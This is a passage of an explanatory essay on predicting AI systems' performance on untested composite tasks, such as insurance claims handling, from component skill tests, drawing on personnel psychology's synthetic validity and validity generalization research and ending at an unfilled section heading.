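# Predicting AI performance on new composite tasks from tests of component skills

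## The inference from tested skills to an untested task

People who evaluate AI systems often have to predict how a system will perform on a task it hasn't been tested on. A common approach is to list the skills the task requires, test each one separately, and use the scores to infer how the system will perform on the whole task. An insurer might check that a system reads documents accurately and does arithmetic reliably before letting it handle claims. A government institute might test whether a model can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, and infer from this how useful it would be in a real cyberattack. Personnel psychologists, who study how employers choose staff, have worked on a similar problem since the 1950s. There are far more kinds of job than anyone can study, and employers still want to know which tests predict performance in the unstudied ones.

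When an evaluator can test the whole task directly, doing so is usually better than inferring performance from tests of component skills. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, argue for testing underlying abilities, but they accept that a system with a single job can reasonably be tested on that job, as when an algorithm is tested on driving to find out whether it can drive a car safely.

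### Why the whole task often goes untested

General-purpose AI systems accept almost any request that a user can put into words, such as Wang and colleagues' example of a mathematical proof in the style of a Shakespeare play. Developers have responded with ever larger benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), but even large benchmarks cannot cover every request. BIG-Bench has more than 200 tasks, including some in biology and medicine, yet Wang and colleagues judge it insufficient for evaluating a general medical assistant because such an assistant would meet so many different situations. Even twenty skills yield 1,140 different combinations of three, and each combination can appear with different documents, tools and wording.

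Other tasks are too dangerous to test directly. For example, researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to develop a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend using safe proxy tasks that require similar abilities, though they acknowledge that performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the real task. They say researchers should first show that the proxy predicts performance on other tasks similar to it before extending the result to the dangerous task. One possible threshold is that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in data not used to fit the prediction.

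The same paper also says that frontier models advance from week to week, while a large study of what people can do with a model's help takes months. It therefore proposes forecasting a new model's "uplift", meaning a person's performance with the AI divided by their performance without it, from a weighted sum of the model's scores on public benchmarks. Researchers would fit the weights on older models and keep human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. This is cheap and quick, but it works only if the old weights still fit the new model.

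It is unclear how reliable such predictions are. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world.

### A claims agent, and the terms

An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps with software tools and little human direction, might be used to settle home insurance claims. A customer writes that a pipe burst and ruined a four-year-old laptop that cost $1,200 and a new rug that cost $400. The agent has to extract these facts from the letter and the receipts, find the policy clause that applies, and calculate the payment. In this example, the clause deducts 20% of the purchase price of electronics for each year of age, and the customer bears the first $250 of any loss. The laptop then counts for $240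 and the rug for $400, so the correct payment is $390. An agent that reads "four years" as "two", or picks the clause on floods, will probably pay the wrong sum even if it is good at arithmetic.

The example is invented, but insurers already run similar systems. Project Nemo, described in Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing*, has handled Australian claims for food spoiled in power cuts since July 2025. It uses seven AI agents: one verifies the coverage, one checks that the weather matches the claim, one looks for fraud, one calculates the payout, and the other three plan, secure and audit the process. A person then makes the payment decision. Automation goes further in German pet insurance, where software extracts the facts from invoices and compares them with the policy data. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of claims in 2025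 were processed fully automatically.

Extracting facts, finding a clause and calculating a payment are component skills, which are abilities that an evaluator can test alone and that a larger task also requires. Settling the claim is a composite task, which is a task where success depends on using several component skills together.

The system is the AI model together with its tools, instructions and settings, as tested or deployed. A claims agent with a calculator and the same agent without one are two systems, even though they use the same model. People can easily miss this difference when they call both the system a developer tests and the system a customer buys "the model". In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) distinguishes four things that this usage conflates: a model's answers on a benchmark, the output of an application built on the model, the work after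 a person has reviewed it, and the consequences of using that work.

Psychologists use the term "criterion" for the outcome they want a test to predict. In an example from the U.S. Department of Labor's 1999 guide *Testing and Assessment*, the test measures a millwright's mechanical skill, and the criterion is how well the millwright services the mill's machines. For the claims agent, the criterion is settling real claims correctly.

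Validity is how far evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of a test score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) explains in its primer on measurement theory that validity applies to what people conclude from scores and do with them, not to the test itself. For example, the Labor Department's guide notes that a problem-solving test may predict well for managers and poorly for clerks. Similarly, a good score on an arithmetic test may be strong evidence that the claims agent will add up a list of receipts correctly, but almost no evidence that it will choose the right clause.

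The validity coefficient measures one part of this. It is the correlation between test scores and the criterion, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, a single employment test typically has a coefficient of 0.21 to 0.35 and rarely exceeds 0.40, because success in a job depends on so many things. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation in performance (0.40 squared). An employer who hires hundreds of people can still gain a good deal from such a test, since small advantages add up over many decisions. Someone deciding whether one particular AI system is safe to release can't average over many cases in this way.

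### Three different predictions

The question "How will the agent do on claims?" can mean at least three things, and evidence that is enough to answer it in one sense may not be enough in the others.

An insurer choosing between three vendors can make do with a ranking of their systems, but an insurer planning its staffing needs to know how many claims out of 1,000 the agent will settle correctly. Suppose component tests lead the insurer to predict success rates of 90%, 84% and 75% for the three systems, and the actual rates are 70%, 64% and 55%. Every prediction is too high by 20 percentage points, so the correlation between predicted and actual rates is 1. The insurer can use these predictions to choose the best system, but that system will fail on 30% of claims instead of the predicted 10%. A validity coefficient cannot reveal this error because it is a correlation, and adding the same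 amount to every prediction leaves a correlation unchanged.

The hardest prediction is whether a particular system will fail on a particular case, such as whether this agent will get the burst pipe claim wrong. A forecast of 84% for every claim can be exactly right on average but can't help decide which claims a person should check. For that, the evaluator needs to know what each claim requires and where the system is weak. Allianz relies on this third kind of prediction every day, because its claims software passes a case to human experts when the system is uncertain. When a claim goes through automatically, a failure that the software did not flag may reach the customer before anyone notices.

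Human intuition about difficulty is a poor guide to whether an AI system can do a task. Bengio and colleagues describe the capabilities of current systems as "jagged", meaning that the systems do excellently on some hard tasks but fail on some easier ones. An insurance claim that looks trivial to an experienced adjuster may therefore still be unsafe to automate.

### Six premises

Wang and colleagues state the hope behind component testing in a strong form. Given an AI system that excels at communication, clinical reasoning and problem solving, they write, evaluators could "confidently predict its performance as a general medical assistant", without testing it on specific tasks and even for medical practices that do not yet exist. To get from the component scores to a conclusion like that about real use, an evaluator needs most or all of the following:

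1. Known components describe the new task.
2. Tests of those components stay valid for new tasks and new systems.
3. The evaluator knows the combination rule, the formula that turns component scores into a prediction for the composite task.
4. A skill works as well inside the larger task as it does alone.
5. Separate skill scores add information beyond general ability.
6. Success on a test of the composite task means success in deployment.

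For the claims agent, the first premise fails when a customer sends two receipts that disagree. The agent has to notice the conflict and ask about it, and noticing is not one of the three listed skills. The scores would not reveal this omission, since they could all be excellent. A list of skills that fits most claims is enough to predict average performance, but a prediction about a single claim, such as the burst pipe, needs a list that fits that claim.

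The second premise can fail in different ways for new tasks and new systems. A test of extraction from typed invoices may no longer be useful when the claims are handwritten. The problem is less obvious with a new system, because the evidence for a test comes from systems that took it earlier, and the same score may not mean the same thing for a system built differently. Wang and colleagues give an example of a larger difference, between humans and AI. Psychologists treat processing speed as an important indicator of human intelligence, but a small AI model typically answers faster than a large one without being more intelligent.

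Suppose the agent scores 95% on extraction, 90% on finding clauses and 98% on calculation. Multiplying the three scores gives a predicted accuracy of about 84%, which is correct if each skill fails independently of the others. Taking the lowest score gives 90%, which is correct if the extraction and calculation errors all fall on claims where the agent had picked the wrong clause anyway. The component scores alone don't show which rule is right, and the two predictions differ by roughly 6,000 wrong settlements over 100,000 claims. The choice of rule matters less for ranking vendors, because both rules may well put the same vendor first.

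The fourth premise is that the component success rates used in the rule still hold inside the whole task. In a calculation test, the agent gets clean figures and a clear instruction. In a real claim, it takes the figures from its own earlier reading, perhaps many steps back, while keeping track of the clause and the customer's other questions. Its 98% success rate may or may not hold under those conditions. Researchers can measure the combined error from premises 3 and 4 as a composition gap, the difference between observed success on the composite task and the success that a stated rule predicts from the components. If the agent settles 75% of test claims correctly where multiplication predicted 84%, the gap is nine percentage points. Either a wrong rule or a skill that weakened inside the task could produce this gap, so premises 3 and 4 are hard to test separately.

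Unlike the other premises, Premise 5 is not needed to predict performance on new tasks. It is needed only for separate scores to be worth having, for example to an insurer choosing between a system that reads well and one that calculates well. If the systems that read documents best were also the best at finding clauses and at calculating, by similar margins, a general factor (a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests) would describe them nearly as well as three separate scores. Predictions about new tasks could still be good, and would be easier to make because they would depend mostly on one overall score, but the evaluator would no longer have a reason to report separate skills.

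The sixth premise applies even to those who never test components. An insurer could run the agent on 500 old claims with known answers, and would then not need the first five premises. It would still need the sixth, because in live use customers may exaggerate, policies may have changed recently, and staff may approve whatever the agent proposes. The evidence for all the premises must also concern the same task, system and conditions because, as Reynolds argues, good support for each step does not automatically amount to good support for the whole inference.

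### Two methods from personnel psychology

Synthetic validity means estimating a test's validity for an unstudied job by combining evidence about the job's components. If a numerical test has predicted bookkeeping performance across many jobs, and a new job consists largely of bookkeeping, a psychologist can estimate the test's validity for the new job without studying anyone who holds it.

Validity generalization means using pooled studies to argue that a test's validity carries over to settings not studied. The argument depends largely on whether validity coefficients vary between workplaces because the workplaces really differ or because small studies give noisy results.

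As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an application of synthetic validity to AI systems under that name. The method is uncommon even in personnel selection. Johnson, Steel and colleagues wrote in *Validation Is Like Motor Oil* (2010) that practitioners and researchers seldom used it and did not understand it well, including those who could benefit most from it. Selection research that involves AI is usually about testing people. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reviews AI that helps employers choose among applicants, and Peh and colleagues design tests of how well people work with an AI assistant.

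Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* presents ADeLe, the nearest equivalent to synthetic validity for AI systems. ADeLe rates tasks on 18 general scales by how much of each ability they require. These ratings form a task's demand profile, which serves the same purpose as a job description in personnel work. The researchers used 16,000 examples, covering 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. They predict whether a system will succeed at a new task by comparing the task's demand profile with the system's ability profile.

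## How synthetic validity predicts performance in an unstudied job

Synthetic validity relies on the first premise, that known components describe the new job. C. H. Lawshe proposed the method in 1952 for employers who couldn't run a validity study. *Building a Joint-Service Classification Research Roadmap* (Campbell and Russell, 1994) gives a small business as the typical case. A firm with three bookkeepers will learn nothing from correlating their test scores with their performance, but it can rely on evidence from the thousands of people who keep books elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to a job that exists nowhere else, if its parts occur in other jobs.

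### From components to a prediction

*The Use of the Position Analysis Questionnaire* (McCormick, DeNisi and Shaw, 1977) breaks the method into three steps. First, researchers describe many jobs in terms of components the jobs may share. Next, they use a sample of jobs for which they have data to work out which human attributes each component requires. Finally, they combine the requirements of the components into an estimate for a whole job. To make an estimate for a new job, a psychologist then only has to find out which components it contains.

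These steps rest on the argument that jobs with some behaviors in common should require the same attributes for those behaviors. The argument does not extend to whatever is unique to one job, including the work of coordinating its parts.

The second step is to fill in a job requirements matrix, a table that the psychologist Marvin Dunnette described in 1982. Each row is a human attribute, and each column is a kind of work. Each cell holds a measure of how closely the two are related, either a correlation or an expert's judgment. Campbell and Russell suspect that one number per cell is too simple because the relationship may change with working conditions, as it would for a claims agent that moved from typed to handwritten invoices.

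Primoff's J-coefficient, from 1955, is an early way of turning such a table into a single figure. Experts list the knowledge, skills and abilities that a test and a job share, then judge how important each one is for the job and how well the test measures it. The coefficient is high when the test measures the attributes that matter most for the job, and psychologists interpret it much like a validity coefficient. They could in principle replace both sets of judgments with measurements, but stable measurements usually require more data than anyone has.

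According to Campbell and Russell, J-coefficients often come out close to ordinary validity coefficients. But if the experts leave out something the job requires, the J-coefficient may be too low, because it doesn't reflect how well the test measures the missing element. An omission has the opposite effect when an evaluator predicts an AI system's success rate. If nobody has listed noticing conflicting receipts as a skill, the predicted rate will be too high for an agent that overlooks them.

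### The correlation with a weighted sum

The third step needs a formula. In the National Research Council's *Modeling Cost and Performance for Military Enlistment* (1994), the psychologist Rodney McCloy notes the usual assumption of synthetic models, that overall job performance is a sum of performance on the components, with or without weights. Suppose that researchers have standardized the components, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the components y₁, y₂ and so on, and their weights w₁, w₂ and so on. The correlation between a test x and performance in the whole job is then

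r = Σᵢ wᵢ r(x, yᵢ) / √( Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ r(yᵢ, yⱼ) )

The numerator adds up the test's correlations with the components, each multiplied by that component's weight. The denominator is the standard deviation of the weighted sum of the components. Its double sum runs over every pair of components, including each component paired with itself, where the correlation is 1.

Suppose a job has two equally important components, and a test correlates 0.40 with the first and 0.20 with the second. With both weights set to 1, the numerator is 0.60. If the two components correlate 0.30 with each other, the double sum is 1 + 1 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 2.60. Its square root is 1.61, so the test's correlation with the whole job is 0.60 / 1.61 = 0.37. If the components correlate 0.80, the double sum is 3.60, its square root is 1.90, and the test's correlation with the whole job drops to 0.32.

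The test's correlation with the total drops even though the test predicts each component as well as before. When the components are correlated, people who are good at one are mostly good at the other, so the totals spread out more. The test accounts for the same amount of variation as before, which is now a smaller share of the variation in totals. With uncorrelated components, the test's correlation with the total would be 0.42, higher than its correlation with either component alone. To work out a test's validity for a job, a psychologist therefore needs to know both how the test relates to every component and how the components relate to each other.

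The component weights also affect the prediction. If the components correlate 0.30, the predicted validity is 0.41 when the first counts three times as much as the second, and 0.29 when the second counts three times as much as the first. The test and the people are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the job is described.

The formula has two limitations for the claims agent. It yields a correlation, which can be used to rank vendors but not to forecast their success rates. It also uses a weighted sum, which lets good arithmetic make up for choosing the wrong clause, but in a real claim good arithmetic can't fix that mistake.

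### What the Position Analysis Questionnaire predicted

The method needs a single set of terms for describing all jobs. Ernest McCormick and his colleagues at Purdue University built one, the Position Analysis Questionnaire, which describes any job through ratings on 187 elements. The elements are general enough to apply to a clerk, a welder or a nurse, and include the use of written materials, the use of keyboard devices, interviewing, noise, and responsibility for the safety of others. Depending on the element, a job analyst rates its importance to the job, the time it takes up, or whether it applies.

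The ratings overlap a good deal, so researchers condensed them with principal components analysis, which replaces many correlated ratings with a few summary scores. An analysis of 2,200 jobs gave 13 overall job dimensions and 32 narrower ones. In job component validity, the form of synthetic validity that uses such dimensions, researchers fit an equation that predicts a job's test requirements from its dimension scores, then apply the equation to other jobs.

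Researchers first had to decide what counts as a job's test requirement. They could use the average test score of people who hold the job, on the theory that a job held by high scorers needs the ability the test measures, or they could use the test's validity coefficient in that job. McCormick and colleagues summarize three studies that tried both, using the nine tests of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the United States Employment Service had given to people in many occupations. Mecham and McCormick ran the first study, Marquardt and McCormick the second, and Mecham the third. The table gives the median multiple correlation across the nine tests, with the range in brackets. Each multiple correlation is between the actual average scores or validity coefficients and the best-fitting combination of job dimensions.

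| Study | Jobs | Predicting average test scores | Predicting validity coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mecham and McCormick, 1969 | 90 | 0.71 (0.59 to 0.80) | 0.47 (0.40 to 0.59) |
| Marquardt and McCormick, 1974 | 149 | 0.73 (0.46 to 0.76) | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.44) |
| Mecham, 1977 | 163 | 0.73 (0.30 to 0.83) | 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.39) |

A correlation of 0.73 accounts for about half of the variation between jobs in average scores, while one of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in validity coefficients. For the third study, Mecham averaged all the questionnaires that shared an occupational code, expecting better job descriptions with steadier scores, but the study had the worst result of the three for validity.

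McCormick and colleagues partly blame the validity coefficients themselves, which suffer from poor measures of performance and from range restriction. Range restriction is a narrowed spread of scores in the group studied, and it usually lowers the observed correlation. Their explanation is reasonable, since an equation can't predict random error in the coefficients. Overfitting may also have contributed. It tends to inflate an equation's apparent accuracy more when the equation is fitted to 90 jobs than when it is fitted to 163, which could explain some of the drop from 0.47 to 0.13.

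Their own study was a harder test because they applied the equations from the government battery, without refitting, to commercial tests of similar abilities. They asked many organizations for data but got usable test figures for only 202 jobs, 79 of them from a single company whose in-house tests might not have been comparable. In the main results for average scores, based on 93 jobs, predicted and actual averages correlated between 0.53 and 0.74 for the five abilities they could study. The correlations for validity coefficients ranged from −0.54 to 0.30. The −0.54 rests on only 13 jobs and probably means little, but none of the validity results would give an employer good reason to skip a local study.

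They also tried to save effort by sorting jobs into families and giving every job in a family the same prediction. For average scores, the correlations fell to a little over 0.5 and were almost the same with 20 families as with 60, so a rough sorting kept much of the dimensions' predictive power.

A second shortcut, which used expert ratings in place of fitted equations, was less dependable. Industrial psychologists had rated how relevant each of 71 human attributes was to each element of the questionnaire. The ratings for verbal comprehension tracked average scores on verbal tests fairly well, with a correlation of 0.42. But across 125 jobs, people in jobs rated as needing more visual perception tended to have lower spatial scores (a correlation of −0.31).

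### People who drift into jobs that fit

McCormick and colleagues concluded, based mainly on the average scores, that their model can identify tests with "substantial validity" for hiring. But average scores describe the people in a job, and inferring what the job requires from them takes another assumption. This is the "gravitational hypothesis", which holds that people drift into jobs that fit their abilities and interests. For example, someone who finds accountancy too hard would leave or never apply, and someone who finds it too easy would move on to a better job. If so, high numerical scores among accountants are evidence that accountancy requires numerical ability.

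Average scores can be high for other reasons, though. If employers trust numerical tests and hire the top scorers, accountants will have high scores whether or not numerical ability helps them at work. An equation that predicts average scores would then partly be predicting hiring habits. Researchers could use validity coefficients to distinguish the two explanations, but the job dimensions predicted those coefficients badly.

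The hypothesis is weaker still where people don't choose their jobs. In 2006 the U.S. Army Research Institute asked a panel of six specialists how the Army could match recruits to jobs without studying every job. Campbell, McCloy and colleagues (2007), in *U.S. Army Classification Research Panel*, pointed out that the hypothesis might not hold in the Army, which assigns recruits largely according to its own needs and so leaves little room for drift. The panel still considered job component validity workable, provided that the Army collected its own data. It advised against borrowing ready-made equations from civilian databases such as the Position Analysis Questionnaire's. Those databases covered civilian jobs, and their validity information was limited to tests of cognitive ability, whereas the Army also wanted to use measures of interests, values and temperament.

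AI systems have no obvious counterpart to this drift. They don't apply for jobs or resign, and the same model may settle insurance claims, write poems and fix software. Companies do replace systems that fail, which might in time match systems to tasks, but price, existing contracts and data security rules also affect which system a company buys. An evaluator therefore can't infer what claims handling requires from the benchmark scores of the systems that insurers use. The evaluator has to measure how well systems with different skills settle claims.

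### Experts in place of data: SYNVAL

The Army's Synthetic Validity Project (SYNVAL), which reported in 1990 and 1991, made the most thorough attempt to build such predictions from expert judgment. An earlier program, Project A, had measured soldiers' performance in a sample of Army jobs. SYNVAL's researchers wanted prediction equations for the Army's other jobs, and they could check their method on the jobs Project A had covered.

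Campbell and Russell describe an earlier exercise from Project A in which 35 psychologists estimated the correlations between 53 human attributes, such as spatial ability, and 72 aspects of performance, such as using maps in the field. The psychologists divided the 3,816 cells of this job requirements matrix among themselves. Their averaged estimates were reliable and reasonably accurate, though consistently lower than the correlations researchers had found in actual studies.

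SYNVAL used a smaller set of 26 attributes. Experienced personnel psychologists estimated how well each attribute would predict performance on each job component. Officers and noncommissioned officers, who knew the jobs, rated how important, frequent and difficult the components were. The researchers combined both sets of judgments with the measured correlations between the attributes to get an equation for each job. The equations used no performance data, so the Army could have written one for a job that didn't exist yet. The work had three phases, covering 3, 7 and then 12 jobs, and the last included a job without any performance data.

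Campbell and Russell report that, after corrections for statistical artifacts, the synthetic equations' validity was about 96% as high as that of equations fitted to the soldiers' actual performance (about 0.48 rather than 0.50, for example). The synthetic equations were somewhat worse at distinguishing one job from another. The jobs were all entry-level and had fairly similar requirements.

SYNVAL also bears on the first premise, because its researchers compared dividing a job by tasks, by general behaviors, and by the attributes the job requires. All three methods gave reliable ratings with about 15 judges and were about equally useful. The researchers chose tasks, partly because task ratings distinguished better between jobs and partly because soldiers found tasks more natural to rate. So an evaluator may be able to use any of several lists of components, as long as the list covers the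 work and the judges understand it.

However, the psychologists had a great advantage over anyone who tries this with AI, because they had read decades of studies on which tests predict which kinds of work. Campbell and Russell warn that the psychologists' estimates may have depended on this knowledge, so judging new kinds of tests or new measures of performance could be harder. Experts on AI systems have a far shorter record to draw on, and intuitions about what these systems will find difficult are often wrong because their abilities are uneven. The 96% result for soldiers is therefore no reason to expect a similar result from a panel that guesses which benchmark scores matter for claims handling.

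### An equation for jobs without performance data

Some researchers were wary of relying so heavily on judgment. McCloy's chapter in the National Research Council volume instead estimates the link between ability and performance from data. It uses multilevel regression, which handles grouped data, here soldiers within jobs. An ordinary regression would fit either one equation for everyone or a separate one for each job. Multilevel regression lets the equation vary between jobs and tries to explain the variation using features of the jobs. Researchers can then estimate the equation for a new job from its features.

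The data came from 8,464 people in 24 military jobs. Each had taken a hands-on test in which an examiner watched them perform parts of the job and scored each step. The predictors were a general aptitude score, a technical aptitude score, education and time in service. No suitable ratings of entry-level military jobs existed, so McCloy and his colleagues matched each military job to a civilian one and used the civilian job's ratings on 44 characteristics from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government reference work. They condensed these ratings into four scores: working with things, cognitive complexity, unpleasant working conditions, and fine motor control. The four scores kept 48% of the variation in the original ratings.

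The weight of general aptitude in any job comes from a simple sum:

weight = 0.074 − 0.030 × (things) + 0.001 × (complexity) − 0.020 × (conditions) − 0.036 × (motor control)

An infantryman's job scores −0.68, −2.41, 2.33 and 0.18 on the four features, which gives general aptitude a weight of 0.039. The combat engineer's job, which had no performance data, scores −0.51, −3.09, 1.90 and −0.97, for a weight of 0.083. So the model predicts that general aptitude matters about twice as much for a combat engineer as for an infantryman. A recruit one standard deviation (about 22 points) above average in general aptitude should score 1.8 points higher on the engineer's hands-on test and 0.9 points higher on the infantryman's.

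Nearly all of this difference comes from fine motor control. Its coefficient is −0.036 with a standard error of 0.025, so the true value could easily be zero. The model produces a specific equation for a job that nobody has studied, but some of its coefficients are very uncertain.

To test such equations, McCloy treated jobs with known results as if they were unstudied. He left out each of the 24 jobs in turn, refitted the model on the other 23, and used it to predict performance in the missing job. He also tried the full model on seven other jobs, all in the Navy or Marine Corps and most of them for mechanics. The correlation between predicted and actual performance averaged 0.38 across the 31 held-out jobs, compared with 0.43 for equations fitted to each job's own data. The second figure is inflated because each of those equations was tested on the same people it was fitted to. After a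 standard adjustment for this, the two methods were almost equal.

This is good evidence that job features can replace a local study, at least within the range of jobs that supplied the data. The 24 jobs covered that range unevenly, since most were low in cognitive complexity. The local equations typically explained only 10% to 20% of the variation in performance, so there was little accuracy to lose by replacing them. The correlation also varied widely between jobs. It was 0.68 for mechanics on one type of Marine helicopter and 0.18 for Air Force air traffic controllers, and there was no way to tell in advance which of these an unstudied job would resemble.

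All of these figures concern ranking people within a job. The model was much worse at predicting how well people in a job perform overall, which the four job features barely explained. The problem is clearest for Army infantrymen and Marine riflemen, whose jobs have identical equations and almost the same average predicted scores, 62 and 61. In the hands-on tests, the infantrymen averaged 70 and the riflemen 53. McCloy explains that the Marine test included tasks that people normally learn in a second tour of duty. An evaluator who predicts an AI agent's success rate from a description of the task faces the same problem, because two sets of insurance claims can require the same skills and still differ greatly in difficulty.

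The scoring of the hands-on tests also suited an additive model. A soldier's score was the average percentage of steps performed correctly, so a soldier could score 90 without getting any task entirely right. In another chapter of the National Research Council volume, Lauress Wise observes that success rates would have been very low if a task had counted only when every step was right. Customers judge claims handling by that stricter standard. The military record therefore supports predictions of how much of a job someone can do, but offers much less support for predictions of how often someone does the whole job correctly.

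### The cost, and why the method is rare

Synthetic validity saves studies, but somebody has to carry out the first ones. The planners of McCloy's project had considered SYNVAL's approach and rejected it as too expensive, because the services other than the Army had neither the job ratings nor the expert estimates that it needs. The Army panel reckoned in 2007 that it would take 20 to 30 validation studies to represent the Army's jobs. Campbell and colleagues compared five ways of extending the results to the remaining jobs, and all five, in full form, required studies on this scale:

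- Group similar jobs, study one typical job in each group, and apply its results to the others.
- Fit a multilevel regression like McCloy's.
- Combine these two, using the regression to separate jobs within a group.
- Start with expert-judged equations as in SYNVAL, and replace them as studies come in.
- Use job component validity, with the Army's own data.

Only the fourth gives the Army something to use from the start. The panel admitted that, until the studies arrived, there would be no real way to test which version of the expert-judged equations was best, except to compare the equations with one another.

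The panel's first priority was a better vocabulary for describing jobs. The Army's own task lists had hundreds of entries per job and were compiled in different ways, so it was hard to see which jobs shared tasks. The general activities in O*NET, a civilian occupational database, were too broad to separate one Army job from another. Both kinds of list also tended to neglect skills such as teamwork and leading one's peers, which job analysts had largely overlooked until shortly before then. This is the main practical difficulty for the first premise. Components have to be general enough to recur in new tasks but specific enough to distinguish between them, and people who list skills tend to write down the technical ones.

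An aptitude test's validity also depends on the measure of performance, so a description of the work isn't enough to predict it. Campbell and colleagues give the example of 30 important tasks in a soldier's job. A written test, a hands-on test and a supervisor's rating of the soldier's usual work all cover the same tasks, yet the same aptitude tests predict the three to different degrees.

AI evaluators could do the groundwork more easily. Each soldier held one job, so researchers could never see how the same person would have done in the other 23. The same AI system can attempt 25 composite tasks and every component test in a night. However, the military data had between 80 and 940 people for each job, while an evaluator who wants to correlate skills with performance across AI systems may have only a few dozen distinct systems.

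Personnel psychologists disagree about how to interpret this record. Johnson and colleagues argued in 2010 that employers should use synthetic validity far more widely. Kevin Murphy, another personnel psychologist, replied by asking why such a promising method is so rarely used. Part of the reason may be that the method is poorly understood, as Johnson and colleagues said, but the Army's experience suggests that money and data matter more. The small business that Lawshe had in mind can't build a matrix of job requirements, so it has to wait for a larger organization to build one. Large organizations have less need for a matrix because they often have enough staff in their main jobs to study those jobs directly.

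Frank Schmidt and John Hunter offered a simpler alternative to synthetic validity. From the late 1970s, they argued that tests of cognitive ability predict performance in nearly every job, and that most of the apparent differences between workplaces in how well the tests predict performance are statistical noise. An employer who accepts this can use the test without first analyzing the job's components.

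## How validity generalization carries a test's validity to new settings

Schmidt and Hunter's claim concerns the second premise, that a test stays valid for tasks and systems nobody has studied. From about 1925 into the 1970s, most personnel psychologists believed the opposite about employment tests. *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology* (DeGeest and Schmidt, 2011) describes how the same test seemed to predict performance in one firm but not in another, even when the jobs looked identical. Psychologists attributed this to local differences in the work too subtle for job analysts to detect. This belief, known as situational specificity, implied that each employer had to pay for its own study of a test's validity.

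In 1977 Schmidt and Hunter attributed the variation to the studies instead. A study may be small, its measure of performance may be poor, or the people in it may all have similar test scores. Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993), in *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods*, restate the hypothesis that if researchers could remove or correct for all such artifacts, they might find no variation in validity between workplaces.

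### How much variation chance produces

In a small study, the correlation between test scores and performance depends heavily on who happens to take part. The variance that this sampling error produces is approximately

(1 − r²)² / (N − 1)

where r is the true correlation and N is the number of people in the study. Suppose that a test has a true validity of 0.25 everywhere and that each employer studies 68 employees. The variance is (1 − 0.0625)² / 67, or 0.0131, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.11. Roughly 95% of the employers would get a validity coefficient between 0.03 and 0.47. Some would abandon the test and others would think it was one of the best available, although it works equally well for all of them.

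Significance tests made the confusion worse. With 68 employees, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant, so only about half of these employers would report that the test predicts performance. DeGeest and Schmidt note that studies in many research areas had about a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, the level that produces the most disagreement. Researchers took the disagreement as evidence that workplaces differ.

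Real data show the same effect of sample size. *GATB Validities*, a chapter in the National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), covers 755 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery. For the battery's cognitive tests, validities were between 0.11 and 0.30 in 52% of all the studies, and in 85% of the 33 studies with more than 300 workers.

### From raw correlations to an estimate

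Validity generalization starts by averaging the coefficients from every available study, weighted by study size. Hunter analyzed 515 studies of the government battery, in which the cognitive tests had an average validity of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between studies.

The researcher then subtracts the variance that chance would produce. Hunter's studies averaged 75 workers, so the formula gives a chance variance of about 0.0119. The observed variance is 0.15 squared, or 0.0225. Subtracting leaves 0.0106, which is a standard deviation of 0.10. Chance therefore accounts for just over half of the observed variance, and the rest is still unexplained.

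The formula requires the true correlation, which nobody knows. Early analyses used each study's own result instead, and Schmidt and colleagues explain why this made chance look less important than it is. If the true correlation is 0.20, a study that finds 0.40 makes the estimated chance variance 23% too small, but a study that finds 0 makes it only 9% too large, so the errors don't cancel out. Using the average correlation across all the studies is more accurate.

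Criterion unreliability is random error in the measure of performance, which is usually a supervisor's rating. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and no test can predict the random part of a rating. Psychologists estimate the reliability of ratings from the correlation between two supervisors' ratings, then divide the test's validity by the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.60, a validity of 0.25 becomes 0.25 / √0.60 = 0.32.

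The last correction is for range restriction, which arises when employers mostly hire people with high scores. Let S be the standard deviation of scores among applicants and s the standard deviation among the people studied. The corrected validity is

R = r(S/s) / √( ((S/s)² − 1) r² + 1 )

If the employees' scores are 80% as spread out as the applicants' scores, S/s is 1.25, and the formula raises 0.32 to 0.39.

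The choice of corrections matters a great deal. The table starts from the same observed validity each time.

| Corrections applied to an observed validity of 0.25 | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Ratings with a reliability of 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Ratings with a reliability of 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Reliability of 0.60, and employees' scores 80% as spread out as applicants' | 0.39 |
| Reliability of 0.60, and employees' scores 67% as spread out as applicants' | 0.45 |

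The corrections also increase the variation that remains after subtracting chance variation. In the 0.39 case, the remaining standard deviation grows from 0.10 to about 0.15. If true validities follow a normal distribution, 80% of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, which here means between 0.20 and 0.58. Psychologists call this range the 80% credibility interval. An employer in a new setting should consider its lower end as well as the mean, because the test's true validity is below that lower end in one setting in ten.

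Sometimes almost no spread in validities remains after correction. DeGeest and Schmidt give the example of 16 studies of a clerical test, each in a different organization, with 30 to 323 people. The validities ranged from 0.02 to 0.39, and only half were statistically significant. Sampling error accounted for 98% of the variation, and the corrected validities had a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The agreement may be partly luck, since the variance among only 16 studies is itself subject to chance. Even so, another employer would have had little reason to assume that the test's validity would be different in its own workplace.

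### The 1989 review of the government's test battery

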